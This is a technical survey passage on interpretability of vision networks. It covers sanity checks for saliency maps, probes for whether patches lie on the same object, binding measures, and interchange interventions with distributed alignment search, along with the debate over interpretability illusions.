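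This is nearly the reverse of the ranking on CLEVR-XAI, where Grad-CAM came last and Guided Backprop did fairly well. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, offer an explanation. If a picture contains only one object, maps for trained and untrained networks may both highlight it, whatever the method. They therefore built tasks with two objects, only one of which mattered. For example, they paired a photograph of an espresso with one of a baboon and trained a network to name the espresso. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for an untrained one, so it passed the sanity check.

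The CLEVR-XAI scores also suggest that Guided Backprop does more than detect edges. An edge detector would give the same map for every question about a picture, so it couldn't favour the target. Guided Backprop put 0.58 of its relevance on the target and 0.72 on all objects together, so about 80% of the relevance on objects fell on the target.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes two further problems with the first test. First, the test favours noisy methods, because two maps of random noise never resemble each other and so get an excellent score. Second, it penalises heatmaps that stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised, though accurate ones should. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can use it, whether its weights are trained or random. When Binder and colleagues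 covered up parts of pictures and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did better than the gradient methods.

So failing the test doesn't prove that a method ignores the network, as *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also argues. But the original warning still applies to the relation network. CLEVR's objects stand on a plain floor, and even untrained convolutional layers respond differently to an edge than to a uniform surface. A map that merely covers all the objects is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything, much weaker than a map that changes with the question.

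### Attention weights as explanations

Researchers have also disagreed about whether attention weights explain a network's output. Some argue that they do because they are part of the computation, so changing them can change the output. Others object that a patch's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value. Suppose a patch gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two others whose values are 0.1 and 5. The first contributes 0.09 and the second 0.5, so the patch with the smaller weight contributes more. In later layers, each patch's vector also contains information from many other patches, so a high weight on one patch doesn't mean that the information came from its pixels.

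*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compares methods on models that answer questions about images. It removes or restores parts of the input in the order of importance each method assigns, and tracks the effect. On correctly answered questions from one benchmark, attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, scored 0.541 for restoring parts (higher is better) and 0.429 for removing them (lower is better). AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, scored 0.560 and 0.380, and the paper's own method scored 0.603 and 0.344. On a second measure of restoring, though, rollout was slightly ahead of AttnLRP. Attention weights therefore contain useful information about where an answer comes from, but methods that trace more of the computation usually do better.

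### Newer evaluations

Recent benchmarks have mostly stopped using a single score. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) tests 15 methods with nine metrics and separately measures whether a map finds the pixels a classifier relies on, whether it falls on the object, and whether it changes for a different class. CLEVR-XAI mainly measures whether the map falls on the object. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tests 13 methods on eight convolutional networks and transformers, using the same 1,000 images, to see whether a method that works on one architecture also works on the other.

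Scores for a map's faithfulness, or its agreement with what the model really does, also need care because researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that aren't equivalent (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). One measure checks whether a map's values add up to the change in the output, which Integrated Gradients satisfies by design. Looking at the maps can't replace these measurements, because methods can produce convincing heatmaps even though deleting the highlighted pixels has less effect than it should, as *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) reports.

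The best method also depends on the pictures. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) tested Grad-CAM on a network that recognises signs. Deleting pixels in the order Grad-CAM ranked them reduced the network's confidence about 2.6 times as fast as deleting them at random. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over the whole grid, which discards information about where that channel mattered. This loss probably matters little when a picture has one main subject, but a lot when a question concerns one of ten solids. Results from photographs of single subjects are therefore a poor guide to which heatmap to trust for a relation network.

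## What can a probe show about internal objects?

A heatmap shows where in the picture the evidence for an answer lies, while a probe tests whether the vectors inside a network carry a particular piece of information, such as whether two patches lie on the same object. Probes have found a good deal of information about objects in vision transformers. But probes can't show that a network uses this information, and sometimes the probe itself has computed most of the result instead of reading it from the network's vectors.

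### How a probe works, and how it can mislead

To train a probe, a researcher runs pictures through a trained network, records the vectors at one layer and labels each vector or pair of vectors. The probe, a small classifier, then learns to predict the labels from the vectors while the network's weights stay frozen. Its score is its accuracy on new pictures, which is informative only when compared with the accuracy of guessing without the vectors.

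A probe learns from labels for the property it is supposed to detect, so it may learn to compute that property itself. A large enough classifier could learn to recognise objects from raw pixels, but this would not show that the pixels represent objects.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They worked with a language model called ELMo and probes that predicted each word's part of speech. For comparison, they created a control task in which every word in the vocabulary received a random tag and kept it wherever it appeared, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. These tags have no basis in language, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real tags and on the random ones is its selectivity:

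| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags. But the large MLP can also memorise nearly all the random ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

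Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued against limiting the probe's complexity. A network's vectors can't contain more information about a sentence than the sentence does, so a stronger probe gives a better estimate of the information in the vectors. The paper recommends using the most accurate probe available and comparing the full vectors with a version that keeps only each word's identity. By this measure, the language model BERT added information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages.

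The two sides are answering different questions. A relation network can use only the information that $g$, a four-layer MLP, can extract from the cells. A probe about as powerful as $g$ would therefore be a sensible choice, even though it would score badly on selectivity.

Later work has refined the controls. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by the length of the shortest message that could convey the labels to someone who already has the vectors, so a probe that has to memorise a lot scores worse. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random tags isolate the probe's contribution. Its own probe learned 74% of the random tags, which would make it unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested otherwise.

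Pictures need different controls because a patch has a position as well as content. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) probes whether a patch belongs to the foreground. As controls, it trains one probe that can use only position and others on networks with random weights. The random networks are a useful comparison because even an untrained transformer passes on information about pixels and positions. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (2025) uses shuffled labels as a control for probes on CLEVR questions. If the test uses new pictures, this control is easier to beat than Hewitt and Liang's, because shuffled labels contain no rule that a probe could learn and apply to new pictures.

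### Do two patches belong to the same object?

Li and colleagues trained the most direct probes for objects, which predict whether two image patches lie on the same object. They used photographs from ADE20K, a dataset with objects outlined by people, and resized them so that DINOv2 divided each into 37 × 37 = 1,369 patches. For training, they sampled 64 patches at a time from each photograph and used every pair.

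Let $x$ and $y$ be the vectors of two patches, and let $\sigma$ be a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The three main types of probe compute

$$\text{linear: } \sigma(w^\top x+w^\top y+b)$$

$$\text{quadratic: } \sigma(x^\top Wy+b)$$

$$\text{pointwise: } p^\top q,\quad p=\mathrm{softmax}(W_cx+b),\quad q=\mathrm{softmax}(W_cy+b).$$

The linear probe gives each patch a score and adds the two scores. The quadratic probe multiplies the numbers in one patch's vector by the numbers in the other's and weights the products with a symmetric matrix $W$, so the order of the patches doesn't matter. The pointwise probe classifies each patch separately, then computes the probability that both belong to the same category. Li and colleagues trained one version whose categories were object classes and another whose categories were numbered objects, up to ten per picture.

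The quadratic probe did best from the middle layers onwards. It was bound to beat the linear one, because adding scores can't express sameness. Take patches $x$ and $x'$ on a cat and $y$ and $y'$ on a dog. To be right about both same-object pairs, the linear probe needs

$$w^\top x+w^\top x'+b>0\quad\text{and}\quad w^\top y+w^\top y'+b>0.$$

Adding these and regrouping the terms gives

$$(w^\top x+w^\top y+b)+(w^\top x'+w^\top y'+b)>0,$$

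so at least one of the two cat–dog pairs also gets a positive score and counts as the same object. Multiplication avoids this. If a single number were $+1$ on the cat and $-1$ on the dog, the product would be $+1$ for both same-object pairs and $-1$ for every mixed pair.

Li and colleagues take the quadratic probe's success as a sign that the network itself stores sameness in a quadratic form, which would suit attention, since attention also multiplies pairs of vectors. But the linear probe would fail on any network, however it stored its objects. Comparing two quadratic probes is more informative. One that could multiply only numbers in the same position in the two vectors did worse than the full one, which suggests that the information is spread across many dimensions.

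The pointwise probes could also fail even if the network kept the objects perfectly distinct. The class version can't tell two cars apart. The version with numbered objects has to assign a patch to, say, object 3 without using information from any other patch, although the numbering is arbitrary. This is close to the responsibility problem that Zhang and colleagues described.

### What the accuracies mean

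Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. Li and colleagues also tried a rule with a single adjustable number, which counts two patches as the same object if the distance between their embeddings is below a threshold. It scored 77.2%, which makes it a better baseline:

| Network | Best accuracy | Above "always different" | Above the distance rule |
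|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | +17.6 | +13.0 |
| ImageNet-supervised | 84.2% | +11.6 | +7.0 |
| CLIP | 82.9% | +10.3 | +5.7 |
| MAE | 76.3% | +3.7 | −0.9 |

DINOv2-Large's result is well above either baseline, and in that network the quadratic probe also beat both the network's own attention scores and plain similarity between vectors. However, those two alternatives had only one trainable number each, while a symmetric $W$ for vectors of 1,024 numbers has over half a million. Li and colleagues report neither a control task nor a probe of an untrained network, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the probe's extra capacity.

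MAE partly fills this gap. It has much the same architecture as the others, and the same kind of probe got very little out of it, so the probe can't be learning to recognise objects from just any set of vectors. Li and colleagues conclude that networks acquire object binding through particular kinds of pretraining. (The comparison with CLIP is less even, because CLIP received each picture as several smaller crops while DINOv2 saw it whole.)

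But MAE does very well on another dataset. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained the same type of probe on pictures of two identical blobs a few pixels apart, where guessing gives about 50%. A smaller MAE network scored 99.0%, the highest of the seven networks they tested. MAE's weakness on ADE20K therefore doesn't show that it lacks information about which patches go together. Perhaps it represents outlines well but hasn't learned to group the parts of a photographed object, which can differ in colour and texture.

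The blobs also help to identify the cues behind such scores. Tartaglini and Lepori tested the probes on pictures in which they had rotated each blob's patches or shuffled them within the blob. This scrambling breaks the continuous outline but leaves each blob's patches in the same region. Accuracy fell, but only to between 81% and 87%. For MAE, the intact outline accounted for about 12 points of accuracy and the other cues for 37. The blobs had the same shape and colour, so much of the 37 must have come from the patches' positions.

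### Two identical cars

Li and colleagues' test for individuation also centers on position. They made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat, and applied the trained probe at each layer of DINOv2-Large. In early layers, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces, such as red bodywork. In the middle layers, it grouped the patches of each vehicle together. In later layers, it increasingly grouped all the red cars as one object.

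A simpler picture, with two identical cars and a boat, shows the trade-off in more detail. Before layer 12 of 24, the probe correctly gave pairs of patches on different cars scores near 0, but in early layers it gave pairs on the same car inconclusive scores of around 0.5. As the same-car scores rose towards 1, the different-car scores rose too, and by the last layer many of these were also close to 1. The network therefore separates the two cars best at an intermediate stage and later groups them by class.

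A plausible reason is that the network discards position. Two identical patches in a transformer can end up with different vectors only because of their position codes, so without position the network cannot distinguish identical cars. Li and colleagues proved for one layer that attention gives two patches the same output if they have the same content and the same position code. They also trained probes to read each patch's coordinates, and the probes' errors grew markedly at layer 21.

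This makes another of their results harder to interpret. They placed four identical cars so that the patch grid divided each in the same way, and subtracted each patch vector of car A from the matching vectors of cars B, C and D. The differences formed three well-separated clusters, which they interpreted as a compact code for object identity. But each patch of car B is also the same distance and direction from the matching patch of car A. A code for location alone could therefore produce the same clusters, and their analysis can't rule this out because it counts any difference due to position as part of the binding signal. To distinguish identity from location, one could compare two patches of a single long object with two patches equally far apart on different objects.

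### Shuffling the binding signal

Li and colleagues went a step beyond reading the signal and tried disrupting it. At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, they used the probe's matrix $W$ to extract a "binding" component from each patch vector, then shuffled these components among the patches of the picture. They retrained simple segmentation classifiers on the altered vectors and measured how well the predicted regions overlapped with the true ones:

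| Measure | Intact | Half shuffled | All shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, separate objects | 35.14% | 31.39% | 28.19% |
| Overlap, object classes | 44.14% | 41.03% | 39.20% |
| DINO training loss | 0.618 | 0.659 | 0.675 |

Performance fell by a relative 20% on finding separate objects and 11% on labelling classes. We would expect this if the component mainly distinguishes one object from another. The training loss also rose, which suggests that the component helps with the pretraining task too.

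A second version replaced each patch's binding component with the average over its true object, and the overlap for separate objects rose to 37.02%. This is weaker evidence because the replacement uses the correct outlines, which supply part of the answer.

The main gap is that the paper reports no control test in which the researchers shuffled an equal number of randomly chosen directions. This matters because shuffling any large component of the vectors is likely to do some damage. Such tests have been standard in research on language models since Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical information from BERT and compared the effect with removing the same number of random directions. Their results also show that a probe's accuracy isn't enough to establish that a model uses the information the probe detects. A probe could detect the start of a phrase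 with 85% accuracy, where guessing gives 59%, but removing that information didn't make BERT any worse at predicting words.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, show how misleading a test without this control can be. They repeated the experiment for detailed parts of speech. Removing the information cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 15%, but removing the same number of random directions cut it to 5%. The first drop is therefore not good evidence that BERT depends on the information, because the method removed hundreds of directions, and losing that many would severely reduce accuracy whatever they encoded. A more precise method that removed only 45 directions gave a clear result. Accuracy fell to 65%, but stayed at 94% when 45 random directions were removed.

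The drop from 35.14% to 28.19% could belong to either kind of case. Li and colleagues state that they "do not establish a causal relationship" between binding and performance on later tasks. They also retrained their classifiers, so the results show what a new classifier can do with damaged vectors rather than how the original network uses intact ones.

### Binding fades with distance

Two patches chosen at random from one object are usually close together, so a probe can score well by linking neighbours. Singal therefore measured how the probe's output depends on distance. For two patches of the same object that are $d$ patch widths apart, the average probability that the probe assigns to "same object" is roughly

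$$P(\text{same}\mid d)=a\,e^{-d/\lambda}+c.$$

The first term equals $a$ at zero distance and shrinks to 37% of its value every $\lambda$ patches. The constant $c$ is the probability that remains for patches very far apart.

For DINOv3 on COCO, another dataset of photographs with outlined objects, the fit gives $\lambda\approx5.5$ and $c\approx0.43$. Singal gives no value for $a$, but we can estimate it from the probability of 0.69 for the nearest pairs. If these are about two patches apart, then

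$$a\approx\frac{0.69-0.43}{e^{-2/5.5}}\approx0.37,$$

and for two patches ten apart,

$$P(\text{same}\mid 10)\approx0.37\times e^{-10/5.5}+0.43\approx0.49.$$

When two parts of an object are ten patches apart, the probe is about as likely to assign them to different objects as to the same one.

The decay appeared with three types of probe, on both datasets, and in both CLIP and the DINO models, but its size depended on the probe. In DINOv3, the drop from near to far pairs ranged from 0.19 to 0.44.

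Distance also seems to explain why the probe does worse on large objects, which contain more pairs of patches that are far apart. The probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs on objects that covered two to four patches, but only 61.6% on objects of 64 patches or more. When Singal compared pairs at the same distance, object size made little difference.

Singal doesn't find the decay surprising, because nearby patches tend to look alike, and puts more weight on the floor of 0.43. But that value is hard to interpret by itself. The probe was trained on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so 0.43 means that it rates distant parts of one object as slightly more likely to belong to different objects. The floor is evidence of binding only if the probe gives a clearly lower same-object probability to patches that are on different objects and equally far apart.

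Singal attributes the floor to the object's class. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at rejecting pairs of patches from two different objects when the objects belonged to the same class. This deficit remained when he matched the pairs for distance or for object size. A simple rule based on the similarity of the two vectors had a deficit of only 5 to 6 points. He concludes that the probe picks up a signal in the network, beyond similarity, that groups patches by class.

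The probe itself could have caused some of the extra deficit. If most different-object pairs in its training pictures came from different classes, the probe could have learned to use "same class" as a shortcut for "same object", which a similarity rule couldn't do. Training a probe only on pairs within one class would show whether the network has more information about individual objects than this probe extracted.

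The probe grouped a patch on part of an object, such as the handle of a mug, with a patch on the rest of the object as often as it grouped two patches of the whole. Because the probe was trained on labels that marked whole objects, this shows that patches can be grouped by whole object using the vectors, but not that the network itself groups them that way rather than by part. Partly hidden objects at first seemed to bind 8 to 10 points better than fully visible ones, but they also tended to be larger and more central. After Singal matched objects for size, the difference was close to zero.

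### Which criteria the evidence supports

Binding has the best support of the six criteria for an object-like representation. The same-object probes show that the network has information about which patches go together, but not whether it also records which features go together. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, using pictures of 18 coloured shapes. They chose the shapes so that colours and forms recurred in different combinations, so knowing which colours and forms are present isn't enough to tell whether there is, for example, a red square.

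They measured the answer in bits. If $O$ lists which combinations are present and $Z$ is the network's representation, the binding information is

$$I(O;Z)=H(O)-H(O\mid Z),$$

the uncertainty about the combinations before seeing $Z$ minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In their test pictures, the initial uncertainty was 39.9 bits. With DINOv2-Large's summary vector, the best probe resolved 19.4 bits, or 48.5%. A probe that could search all the patch vectors resolved 36.8 bits, or 92.2%.

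After Huang, Li and colleagues subtracted what the features alone reveal, a linear probe recovered 0.8% of the binding information in the summary vector, while a quadratic probe recovered 37.9%. Someone who tried only the linear probe would have concluded that the vector contained no binding information.

The high score for the patches is limited evidence of a special binding mechanism, because the shapes didn't overlap. A patch on a red square contains both the colour and at least part of the form, so the grid alone keeps most features of one object together. On CLEVR scenes, where solids can hide one another, lowering the camera to increase the overlap reduced the share of binding information from 58.7% to 45.0%. These scores come from the summary vector combined with an average over the patches. The drop is compatible with Singal's result on hidden objects, which concerned whether visible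 patches go together, not which colour goes with which shape.

The evidence for individuation is partial. The middle layers of DINOv2 can separate two identical cars, but they may do so by location, and objects of the same class are generally harder to separate. The experiment with coloured shapes can't test individuation, because its definition of an object rules out two objects with identical features.

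The evidence on coverage is mixed. The probe groups handles with mugs, but its ability to link parts of the same object weakens within a distance of a few patches. None of these probes test whether a vector encodes the hidden part of an object, because they only compare visible patches.

The remaining criteria are mostly untested. A vision transformer spreads a large object over dozens of vectors, so it doesn't give each object a single vector, although each vector could be free of other objects' features. The pictures are still, so the probes can't test whether a representation follows an object as it moves. A probe alone can't test editability either, because it changes nothing in the network.

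### Networks that learned only from answers

Most of these networks learned from very large image collections, without anything like a relational question. The supervised transformer comes closest to answer-only training because it learned to name the main object in a photograph from labels alone. Its 84.2% score suggests that training without object outlines can still give a network information about which patches belong together. But naming one object doesn't require comparing objects, and with no untrained network to compare against, we can't rule out that some of the score comes from the architecture and the pixels.

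Nobody seems to have published a same-object probe of a relation network's cells. The nearest work, *Learning Relationship-aware Visual Features* (Messina, Amato and colleagues, 2018), used a relation network to search for pictures with given relationships among their objects. Good search results would show that the network's features contain useful information about relations, but not whether any of them stands for a single object.

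The results from transformers don't easily apply to the CLEVR model. In a transformer, attention can mark two distant patches as parts of one car, but the CLEVR model's cells can't exchange information. If two cubes on a plain floor are identical in every pixel and exactly 16 or 32 pixels apart, their cells hold the same numbers (except near the border or other objects), and no probe could tell the cubes apart until the model attaches each cell's coordinates.

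$g$ is therefore the first place where the relation network could work out whether two cells show the same solid, because it receives both cells and their coordinates. A probe of $g$'s output for each pair would be a better test than a probe of the cells. A linear probe would be enough, because $g$ has already combined the two cells, so the argument about the cat and the dog no longer applies. For comparison, the test would also need the same probe on an untrained $g$ and another probe that received only the coordinates, since neighbouring cells often show the same solid.

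## What can changing the activations show?

Even a perfect probe of $g$'s output would leave open whether the relation network uses what the probe reads. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a toy network that shows why. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden numbers and then into an output:

$$h=(x,\;0,\;x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x.$$

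A probe could read $x$ perfectly from either $h_1$ or $h_3$, but $h_1$ has a weight of 0 and never affects the output. To tell the two apart, we have to change each one and see whether $y$ changes. $h_2$ is always 0, so a probe can't read anything from it, but changing it would change the output.

Li and colleagues also changed activations when they shuffled the binding signal in DINOv2, but they could predict only that performance would fall. An interchange intervention replaces one piece of information with another, so researchers can use their hypothesis about what the activations encode to predict which new answer the network should give.

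### Swapping one colour

Lepori and colleagues trained transformers to judge whether two objects match in both shape and colour. They hypothesised that the network first extracts the shape and colour of each object, then compares the shapes and the colours, and answers "same" only if both match.

Take a base image with an orange cross and a brown cross, for which the correct answer is "different". The source image contains a brown cross and an object that doesn't match it, so its correct answer is also "different". The intervention has four steps:

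1. Run the network on the source image and record the vectors of the patches that cover the brown cross, at layer 3 for example.
2. Run the network on the base image as far as the same layer.
3. In the vectors for the orange cross, replace the part that supposedly encodes colour with the matching part from the source. Leave everything else alone.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read off the answer.

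If that part encodes colour and the later layers use it, the network should now treat the orange cross as brown and answer "same". "Same" is the wrong answer for both images, so the swap can't succeed by copying the source image's answer.

The researchers also ran swaps in the other direction, putting a new colour into one of two matching objects and predicting "different". Using both directions helps rule out two other explanations for the results. General damage to a vector could make matching objects look different, but it is unlikely to make different objects match. A swap that accidentally turned both crosses brown would produce the predicted "same" in the first direction, but in the second it would leave the objects matching, and the prediction would fail.

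### Finding the part to swap

A network can encode colour in the same numbers as other properties. Suppose a vector has two numbers whose sum encodes colour and whose difference encodes shape. The base object is $(3,1)$, with a sum of 4 and a difference of 2, and the source object is $(1,5)$, with a sum of 6 and a difference of −4. Copying either number from the source changes both colour and shape. To copy only the colour, we need the source's sum of 6 and the base's difference of 2, which gives $(4,2)$.

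Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which combinations to swap. It rotates the vectors into new coordinates, swaps some of the coordinates and rotates back:

$$h'=R^{-1}\big(m\odot Rh_{\text{source}}+(1-m)\odot Rh_{\text{base}}\big).$$

Here $R$ is the rotation, $m$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the coordinates to swap, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts $R$ so that the answers after a swap match the hypothesis as often as possible. Lepori and colleagues also learned $m$, with a penalty that favoured swapping few coordinates. They ran a separate search for each property at each layer, using 2,000 pairs of images. The final score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new swaps that produce the predicted answer.

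### Same and different

The simple task used 256 kinds of object (16 shapes in 16 colours) on a white background. A harder task, relational match-to-sample, showed two pairs of objects. The correct answer was "same" if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither, so the network had to judge each pair and then compare the judgements. Children younger than six struggle with this task.

Lepori and colleagues trained each network on 6,400 images per task. They also tested the networks from the simple task on photorealistic pictures of 3D objects, without further training:

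| Pretraining | Simple task | Harder task | Photorealistic pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% |
| MAE | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet labels | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% |
| DINO | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% |
| None | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

In the first six of CLIP's 12 layers, attention from an object's patches went mostly to other patches of the same object. Attention between the two objects in a pair peaked next, and in the harder task, attention between pairs peaked after that. A person might work through the problem in the same order. DINOv2 showed a similar but less clear sequence, while DINO and MAE mixed attention within objects and attention between objects throughout.

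The sequence is neither necessary nor sufficient for good answers. MAE scored 93.4% on the harder task without showing the sequence, and DINOv2 showed it on the photorealistic pictures but answered at chance. The swaps are better evidence about what the early layers produce.

In the early layers of CLIP and DINOv2, swapping an object's colour or shape changed the answer as predicted without disturbing the other property. In CLIP, success fell to chance or below from layer 5 onwards (counting from 0), presumably because the network had already made the comparison or moved the information elsewhere. As a control, the researchers copied the colour or shape of the wrong object in the source image, which should not have produced a match. These swaps produced the target answer no more often than chance.

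The copying method also provides some evidence about coverage. In the networks with 16-pixel patches, each object covered four patches. While searching for the subspace, the researchers shuffled the source object's four patches, so information from its bottom-left patch could go into the base object's top-right patch. If each patch encoded only its own quarter of the shape, this would have jumbled the shape. The search therefore favoured a subspace in which every patch carried the whole shape. In the final tests, however, the researchers copied information from each patch to the matching patch, which could have worked even if each patch encoded only a quarter of the shape. Shuffling the patches there too would have made the test stronger.

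### Vectors the network had never produced

Lepori and colleagues next asked whether the comparison works only for the colours and shapes the network has seen. They put the same artificial vector into the colour part of two objects that differed only in colour, which should change the answer to "same". They also put two different artificial vectors into matching objects, which should change the answer to "different".

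Adding the vectors of two real objects worked best, and averaging them worked fairly well. Vectors with each number drawn separately from its usual range worked poorly, and vectors of random noise didn't work at all. The network therefore hadn't just memorised a list of matching pairs, but it couldn't compare arbitrary vectors either.

The failures are harder to interpret than the successes. The added and averaged vectors kept the natural differences between an object's four patches, but the researchers copied the same sampled or random vector into all four. Drawing a vector's numbers separately also removes any correlations between them. Later layers may have failed because the input was so unnatural, even if the comparison itself is quite general.

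### A judgement that stays readable

In the harder task, the network has to represent whether each pair matches before it can answer. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe to read this intermediate result. In CLIP, the probe's accuracy reached its maximum at about layer 5 and stayed there through the remaining layers.

The probe also gave a direction for "same" and another for "different". Adding the "different" direction to a matching pair at layer 5 reliably made the network behave as if the pair didn't match. Adding the direction for the relation a pair already had changed little, so the change in behavior didn't come from disturbing the vectors in general. In deeper layers, the same intervention mostly stopped working, although the probe remained just as accurate.

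Here a probe can still read information that no longer affects the answer, at least through those patches. The network may instead have copied the judgement to background patches, which receive most of the objects' attention after layer 6, or a push of the same size may be too weak in deeper layers. But the probe's accuracy alone would not have revealed any change. The intervention worked very well in DINOv2 and much less well in DINO, MAE and the network pretrained on ImageNet labels.

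### Learning from answers alone

The transformer without pretraining was trained most like the relation network, because it learned only from "same" or "different" labels. On the simple task, it scored 80.5% when training included all 256 kinds of object and 76.5% when training included only 32 combinations of shape and colour. It stayed at chance on the harder task.

Lepori and colleagues then added two terms to the training error. One rewarded the network for storing shape in one half of each vector and colour in the other. The other rewarded attention within objects in early layers, and between objects and then between pairs in later ones. These are the results with 32 combinations:

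| Added training terms | Simple task | Simple, new combinations | Harder task | Harder, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 76.0% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Separate features | 94.6% | 86.1% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Staged attention | 93.9% | 92.3% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Both | – | – | 94.1% | 77.4% |

(A more detailed comparison in the same paper gives 91.4% instead of 94.1% for the two terms together.)

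Both terms supply information that the answers alone do not. The first requires labels for each object's shape and colour, and the second requires knowing which patches belong to which object. The same architecture could therefore learn the harder task, but not from the answers alone. This counts against any general claim that training on relational questions is enough to produce object representations.

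It is weaker evidence about the relation network. With no added terms, the transformer got only 49.2% of its training images right on the harder task, and so learned nothing useful. The relation network succeeded at CLEVR, and the question is what a successful network represents. The relation network also had about 700,000 questions to learn from, and its architecture compares pairs from the start, whereas transformers usually need a lot of data.

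Transformers aren't the only networks with this difficulty. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained a convolutional network and a transformer from scratch to compare irregular closed outlines. Both stayed at chance on new outlines, even though the researchers tried five learning rates. With CLIP pretraining, the transformer scored 99.6%. It also averaged 97.8% on three other kinds of object, including photographs, without further training.

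### Objects that fit the grid

Lepori and colleagues arranged their pictures in a way that largely separated the objects for the network. Each object lay inside a single 32-pixel patch or exactly four smaller ones, and no patch contained parts of two objects. In the harder task, one of the pairs always appeared in the top left corner. The researchers chose this arrangement so they would know which vectors to swap.

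The experiment therefore provides little evidence about individuation, or about how a network would keep two touching objects apart. It mainly tests editability, on which CLIP and DINOv2 do well. In the photorealistic pictures, objects had no such alignment and some partly hid others. CLIP still answered correctly on 93.9% of these pictures, and its attention went through the same stages, but the paper reports no swaps on them.

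The CLEVR model would be harder to test. About a dozen of its cells each cover part of a large object, so an experimenter would first have to find which of them encode the object's colour.

### An effect the network does not normally use

DAS searches for any swap that produces the predicted answer, and Makelov and colleagues showed that it can find one that has little to do with how the network normally works. In their toy network, suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden vectors are $(1,0,1)$ and $(5,0,5)$. Swapping the third number changes the output to 5, as it should. Now swap along the direction $v=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1,0)$ instead, which combines the number that the output ignores with the one that is always 0:

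$$h'=(1,0,1)+\big[v\cdot(4,0,4)\big]v=(1,0,1)+(2,2,0)=(3,2,1).$$

The output is again $2\times2+1\times1=5$. The swap connects the first number, which differs between the inputs, to the second, which can change the output, and the result looks exactly like a swap of the real signal.

The researchers found a similar effect in GPT-2, a small language model. The task was to complete a sentence about two people in which one of them gives something to the other, so the missing word is the name that appears only once. They used DAS to find a direction encoding which name came first. They measured how far a swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, with values above 100% meaning that the preference was reversed on average:

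| Where they swapped | Learned direction | Without the part that later steps ignore | All activations there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside an MLP layer | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Swaps in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, gave consistent results. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the next step ignores, and swapping the entire layer had the opposite effect. DAS could still find an effective direction after the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random ones, so its success in that layer can't show what the layer had learned.

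The group that developed DAS disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the same test to the third number in the toy network, which does carry the signal. Removing the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output leaves $(0,0.4,0.2)$. A swap along the remaining direction gives 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the real signal would also count as an illusion.

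That calculation depends on the length of the remaining direction. Makelov and colleagues define swaps using directions of length 1, and rescaling $(0,0.4,0.2)$ to that length brings the output back to 5. But removing the ignored part of either direction leaves a multiple of $(0,2,1)$, so the misleading direction also passes, and the test can't distinguish the two in such a small network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where later steps read many directions at once.

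Wu and colleagues also pointed out that the swap in the MLP layer changed the predicted name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one that shifts half the preference matters. The two groups' measurements agree, but they interpret the MLP result differently. In both papers, swaps in the residual stream changed the predicted name in 70% to 75% of cases, compared with about 4% in the MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to misleading results, and Lepori and colleagues made their swaps there as a precaution.

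### Maps that are too flexible

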